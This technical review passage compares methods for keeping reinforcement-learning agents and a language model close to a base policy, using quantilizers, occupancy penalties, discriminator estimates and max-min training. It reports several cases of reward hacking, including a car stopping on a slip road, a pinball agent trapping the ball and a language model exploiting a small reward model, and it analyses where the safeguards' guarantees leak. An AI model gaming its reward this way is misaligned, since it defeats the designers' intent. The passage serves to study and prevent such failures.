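In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which an agent can exploit the stated reward.

| Task | Stated reward | True reward | What a full optimiser did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished | 901 |
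| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Staying upright and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Carey built a quantilizer by training a network to imitate the fraction q of demonstrations with the highest stated reward. Carey compared it with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the stated reward.

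In all three tasks, the optimisers earned a high stated reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers earned a higher true reward than they did. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. People who leaned further forward in that task also tended to hop better, so the top 1% of demonstrations by lean were better than average. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

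These experiments do little to test the 1/q bound. Carey's guarantee for quantilizers applies only to Video Pinball, the one task where the hidden part of the reward is never positive. The top 1% of 380 games is only about four games, too few to learn a distribution from. In Hopper, the demonstrators could push each joint fully one way, fully the other way or not at all, but the trained agents applied the average of the predicted pushes, so they could use forces that no demonstrator had used, which a ratio cap forbids. The only agent that clearly outperformed imitation did not obey this cap.

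### Penalties for leaving the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues used harder tasks and replaced the cap with a penalty. In a traffic simulator, automated cars join a motorway among human drivers. The stated reward is the average speed of all cars, and the true reward is based on commuting time. Without a penalty, an automated car stops on the slip road forever. Motorway traffic then flows freely, but the cars behind the stopped car never arrive.

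In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the stated reward favours spending less on insulin, and the true reward measures the patient's health risk. In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the stated reward omits the political cost. The fourth environment is a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and all the tomatoes appear watered when the robot stands in a sprinkler.

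The base policies in the first three environments imitate, respectively, a model of human driving, a standard insulin controller, and a mixture of real and invented government strategies. In the grid, the base policy is that of a well-trained robot that acts at random 10% of the time.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The penalty is on the chi-squared divergence between state-action occupancies. The last column divides the penalised agent's improvement over the base policy by the improvement of an agent trained directly on the true reward.

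| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | With penalty | Trained on true reward | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −11.17 | −2.65 | 11% |
| Tomato grid | 2.35 | 5.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 | Over 100% |

The penalty prevented the collapse in every environment. In the tomato grid, the penalised agent beat the agent trained on the true reward, so training on the true reward had not found the best policy. In the pandemic simulator, the penalty brought little improvement. A KL penalty on states alone did better there, scoring −10.24, but still closed only 21% of the gap. This may be because the best lockdown policies differ greatly from anything in the base policy, in which case any limit on departures from it would sacrifice a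 lot of reward.

Penalties on action probabilities were less reliable. They worked fairly well in traffic, where the chi-squared version reached −1.29. In the glucose simulator, the best one scored −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy. This fits the earlier insulin example, in which small changes at each step had large effects over time.

#### Choosing the penalty without the answer

For each kind of penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues tried several coefficients and reported the one with the highest true reward. A real designer could not do this, because the true reward is unknown.

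The coefficient from their theorem, σ·√(1 − ρ²), depends on the unknown correlation ρ between the stated and true rewards. A designer who knows only that ρ is positive would have to use the largest possible coefficient, σ, which is the stated reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The full results include this setting:

| Environment | Base policy | Best coefficient | Coefficient σ |
|---|---|---|---|
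| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.15 | −1.85 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −47.6 | −113.3 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −11.17 | −12.20 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 9.17 | 7.99 |

The share of the gap closed falls to 32% in traffic and about 1% in the pandemic simulator. In the glucose simulator, the agent does worse than the base policy. If ρ is positive, the exact optimum at this coefficient could not do worse than the base policy, so the shortfall must come from the approximations in training.

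The best penalty coefficient was a fifth of σ in three environments and a fiftieth of σ in the pandemic simulator. The theorem gives coefficients this small only for correlations of about 0.98 and 0.9998, respectively. If the real correlations were lower, the best agents performed well without the theorem's guarantee.

A penalty that is slightly too weak can fail abruptly. In the traffic experiment, half the best coefficient still gave a median of −1.35, but the results varied so widely that some of the five runs must have failed badly. With a quarter of the best coefficient, the median fell to −54.35.

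#### A language model with a weak judge

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model to score highly on a small reward model, a network that rates answers, and used a much larger reward model as the true reward. The base policy's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the standard KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94.

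The two penalties differed more in their worst runs. Another language model chose the chi-squared runs' answers over the base policy's 52% to 54% of the time, depending on the run. For the KL runs the range was 12% to 54%, because the policy in one of the five runs had learned to exploit the small reward model. The theory predicts this pattern for a penalty that grows only slowly at large ratios, though one failed run is weak evidence.

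### Estimating the ratio from samples

In a large environment, nobody can directly calculate the ratio L between the agent's and the base policy's occupancies, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a classifier called a *discriminator*.

In each round of training, they run both policies and collect the states and actions that each visits. The discriminator gives every pair a number d(s, a), which should be high for pairs typical of the agent. They train it to minimise

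E_base[ln(1 + e^d)] + E_π[ln(1 + e^(−d))].

A single pair contributes μ_base·ln(1 + e^d) + μ·ln(1 + e^(−d)) to this loss. The derivative with respect to d is zero when e^d = μ/μ_base, so a perfectly trained discriminator outputs ln L. The method, called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), subtracts a penalty based on the discriminator's output from the stated reward, updates the agent and starts the next round.

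Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original program trained the discriminator too little. In the traffic simulator, its loss stayed at about 1.4, where it had started. If d is zero everywhere, the loss is 2·ln 2, or about 1.39, and the estimated ratio is 1 everywhere, which implies that the agent behaves exactly like the base policy. When they trained the discriminator for longer in each round, the loss fell below 0.2, so the two policies were easy to tell apart. The problem may not be equally serious in every simulator, since Laidlaw and colleagues had found that the estimates closely matched the correct ratios in the glucose simulator.

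With the original training, the traffic agent spent about 0.038% of its time in states and actions that the base policy apparently never visited. Training the discriminator for longer reduced this to 0.018%. In the tomato grid, where visits can be counted directly, the share fell from 0.025% to 0.003%.

These shares are small, but the guarantee gives no protection at pairs the base policy never visits. If each step at such a pair had an unlisted cost of 1,000,000, the base policy's expected cost would be zero and the traffic agent's would be 382. The discriminator found no unvisited pairs in the pandemic and glucose simulators, but Liu, Sun and Zheng warn that it may have failed to detect them.

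#### Why estimation weakens the guarantee

Underestimating a pair's ratio loosens the limit on harm there by the same factor, as does overestimating the base occupancy. These errors tend to be largest at pairs the base policy rarely visits.

Suppose the base policy visits some pair once in a million steps. A batch in the traffic experiments has 40,000 steps, so only about 4% of the base policy's batches contain the pair. An agent that visits the pair five times as often averages 0.2 visits per batch, and an agent that visits it 25 times as often averages one. No discriminator can reliably distinguish these two agents from one batch, although the first stays within the cap for q = 0.2 and the second exceeds it fivefold.

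Liu, Sun and Zheng prove a bound on the discriminator's average error. Part of the bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data. The average is weighted by the base policy's occupancy, so an error of 1,000 in the ratio at the one-in-a-million pair adds only 0.001 to the average error. But if that pair has a cost of 1,000,000, the same error leaves an expected cost of 1,000 undetected.

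Practical adjustments weaken the protection further. Laidlaw and colleagues cap the penalty at each pair because training without a cap failed with numerical errors. They also drop the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating the chi-squared divergence. Suppose an agent spends 0.5% of its time at pairs that it visits 1,000 times as often as the base policy does. Those pairs add about 5 to the true divergence, but the trimmed estimate leaves them out, even though the advantage of chi-squared over KL is its strong response to such large ratios.

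### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng also changed the objective. Their *max-min* agent maximises its performance under the worst reward that has correlation ρ with the stated one, using the exact bound given earlier. They compared it with ORPO and with a version of ORPO whose discriminator they trained for longer.

The worst-case figures in the table are in standard deviations from the base policy's average, and they exclude states that the base policy never visited. The true rewards are on their original scales. The base policies' scores differ from those in the earlier table, so the relevant comparison is within each row.

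| Environment | True: base policy | True: ORPO | True: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: ORPO, longer training | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato grid | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
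| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | Not tested | −0.10 |

Max-min training greatly improved the worst case in traffic and the pandemic simulator. It earned somewhat less true reward than ORPO in three of the five environments and somewhat more in the other two. ORPO did worse than the base policy in the pandemic simulator, although Laidlaw and colleagues had reported a small improvement there.

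However, all the worst cases are negative, while copying the base policy gives a worst case of exactly zero, so none of these agents is guaranteed to do at least as well as the base policy. An exact solution of the max-min problem would have a worst case of at least zero, because copying the base policy is always an option. Training did not get close to that solution in traffic or the pandemic simulator.

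The agents were also far from satisfying any useful ratio cap. With q = 0.2, the chi-squared divergence is at most 4, so the worst case cannot be below −2. The max-min agent in traffic had a worst case of −268, which implies a divergence at least in the thousands. The divergence plus one is the average ratio over the states and actions that the agent visits, so this agent must have visited some of them thousands of times as often as the base policy did.

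Liu, Sun and Zheng chose ρ by training agents with values from 0.1 to 0.9 and comparing their worst cases. This method does not use the true reward, which Laidlaw and colleagues used to choose their coefficient. But the results depend heavily on ρ. In the tomato grid, four of the nine settings gave a true reward of 1.02 or less, below the base policy's 5.96. In traffic, agents trained with ρ set to 0.3 or 0.4 beat the base policy, while those trained with 0.1, 0.2 or any value from 0.5 to 0.8 did worse.

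#### A feature missing from the list

Liu, Sun and Zheng tested their max-min agent against both listed and unlisted harms. They used the version for rewards built from known features, which in the pandemic simulator are infections, the strictness of the lockdown and how smoothly it changes. Over such rewards, the agent's worst case was 0.65, a guaranteed improvement on the base policy. When they added political cost, which was not among the known features, the worst case fell to −0.17. In traffic, a similar change lowered it from 0.20 to −0.12.

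The general max-min agent, which assumes no list of features, scored the same in both tests. Its worst case was −0.06 in traffic and −1.11 in the pandemic simulator. Wider protection therefore made the agent insensitive to the missing feature but did not always make it safer. In the pandemic simulator, the agent that relied on the incomplete list had a better worst case even when political cost was included.

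### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies trains a CMDP agent. Experiments on constrained training normally measure reward and the listed costs, as Tangri and Calliess did when they checked how reliably each method met its limit. No published experiment, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to compare a ratio cap with a CMDP on a harm outside the list. The same gap exists for language models trained with both a cost budget and a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

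The closest substitutes for a CMDP agent are the agents that Laidlaw and colleagues trained without a penalty, because a CMDP agent would behave the same way if its budgets were too loose to restrict it. In the glucose simulator, the true reward of an agent trained without a penalty was about eight times as negative as the base policy's. This result is not evidence about CMDP agents whose budgets do restrict them.

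The existing experiments also cannot confirm the 1/q bound. Each environment has one true reward or a limited family of them, while the bound covers every non-negative cost. Most of the agents had a chi-squared or KL penalty, which allows some probability ratios between the agent and the base policy to become very large. The experiments are better evidence that keeping an agent near a base policy with a well-chosen penalty usually prevents the failures that researchers already know how to produce.

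A direct comparison could start with an environment as small as the tomato grid, where linear programming gives exact solutions. Researchers would solve the problem with budgets alone, with occupancy caps alone and with both, then find the largest ratio of each agent's occupancy to the base policy's. That ratio is the highest multiple of its base level that any additive cost can reach, so they could find the worst case without inventing hidden harms. They could also score the agents on many plausible harms. If harmful behaviour usually raises a listed cost too, budgets may protect better in practice than their worst case suggests.

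The pandemic simulator would suit a larger test. The agents would have budgets for infections and lockdown strictness, while political cost stayed hidden. The researchers would fix q and the budgets before looking at the political cost. They could add a second hidden harm that the base policy causes once in 10,000 steps, scaled so that its expected cost under that policy is 1. A million steps of the base policy would contain about 100 such events, enough to check how often the harm occurs. An agent that truly obeys a cap with q = 0.2 would have an expected cost of at most 5 from this harm, and any excess would measure how much protection was lost by relying on an estimated ratio.

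Experiments with language models avoid having to estimate probabilities, because both the trained model and the reference model give an exact probability for every answer. One model could have a budget for a listed harm, such as insults, and the usual KL penalty. Another could choose the best of N answers sampled from the reference model, which needs no further training and makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is under the reference model. The test would then compare how often the two models, at equal levels of helpfulness, produce a harm that neither method had measured, such as false medical advice.
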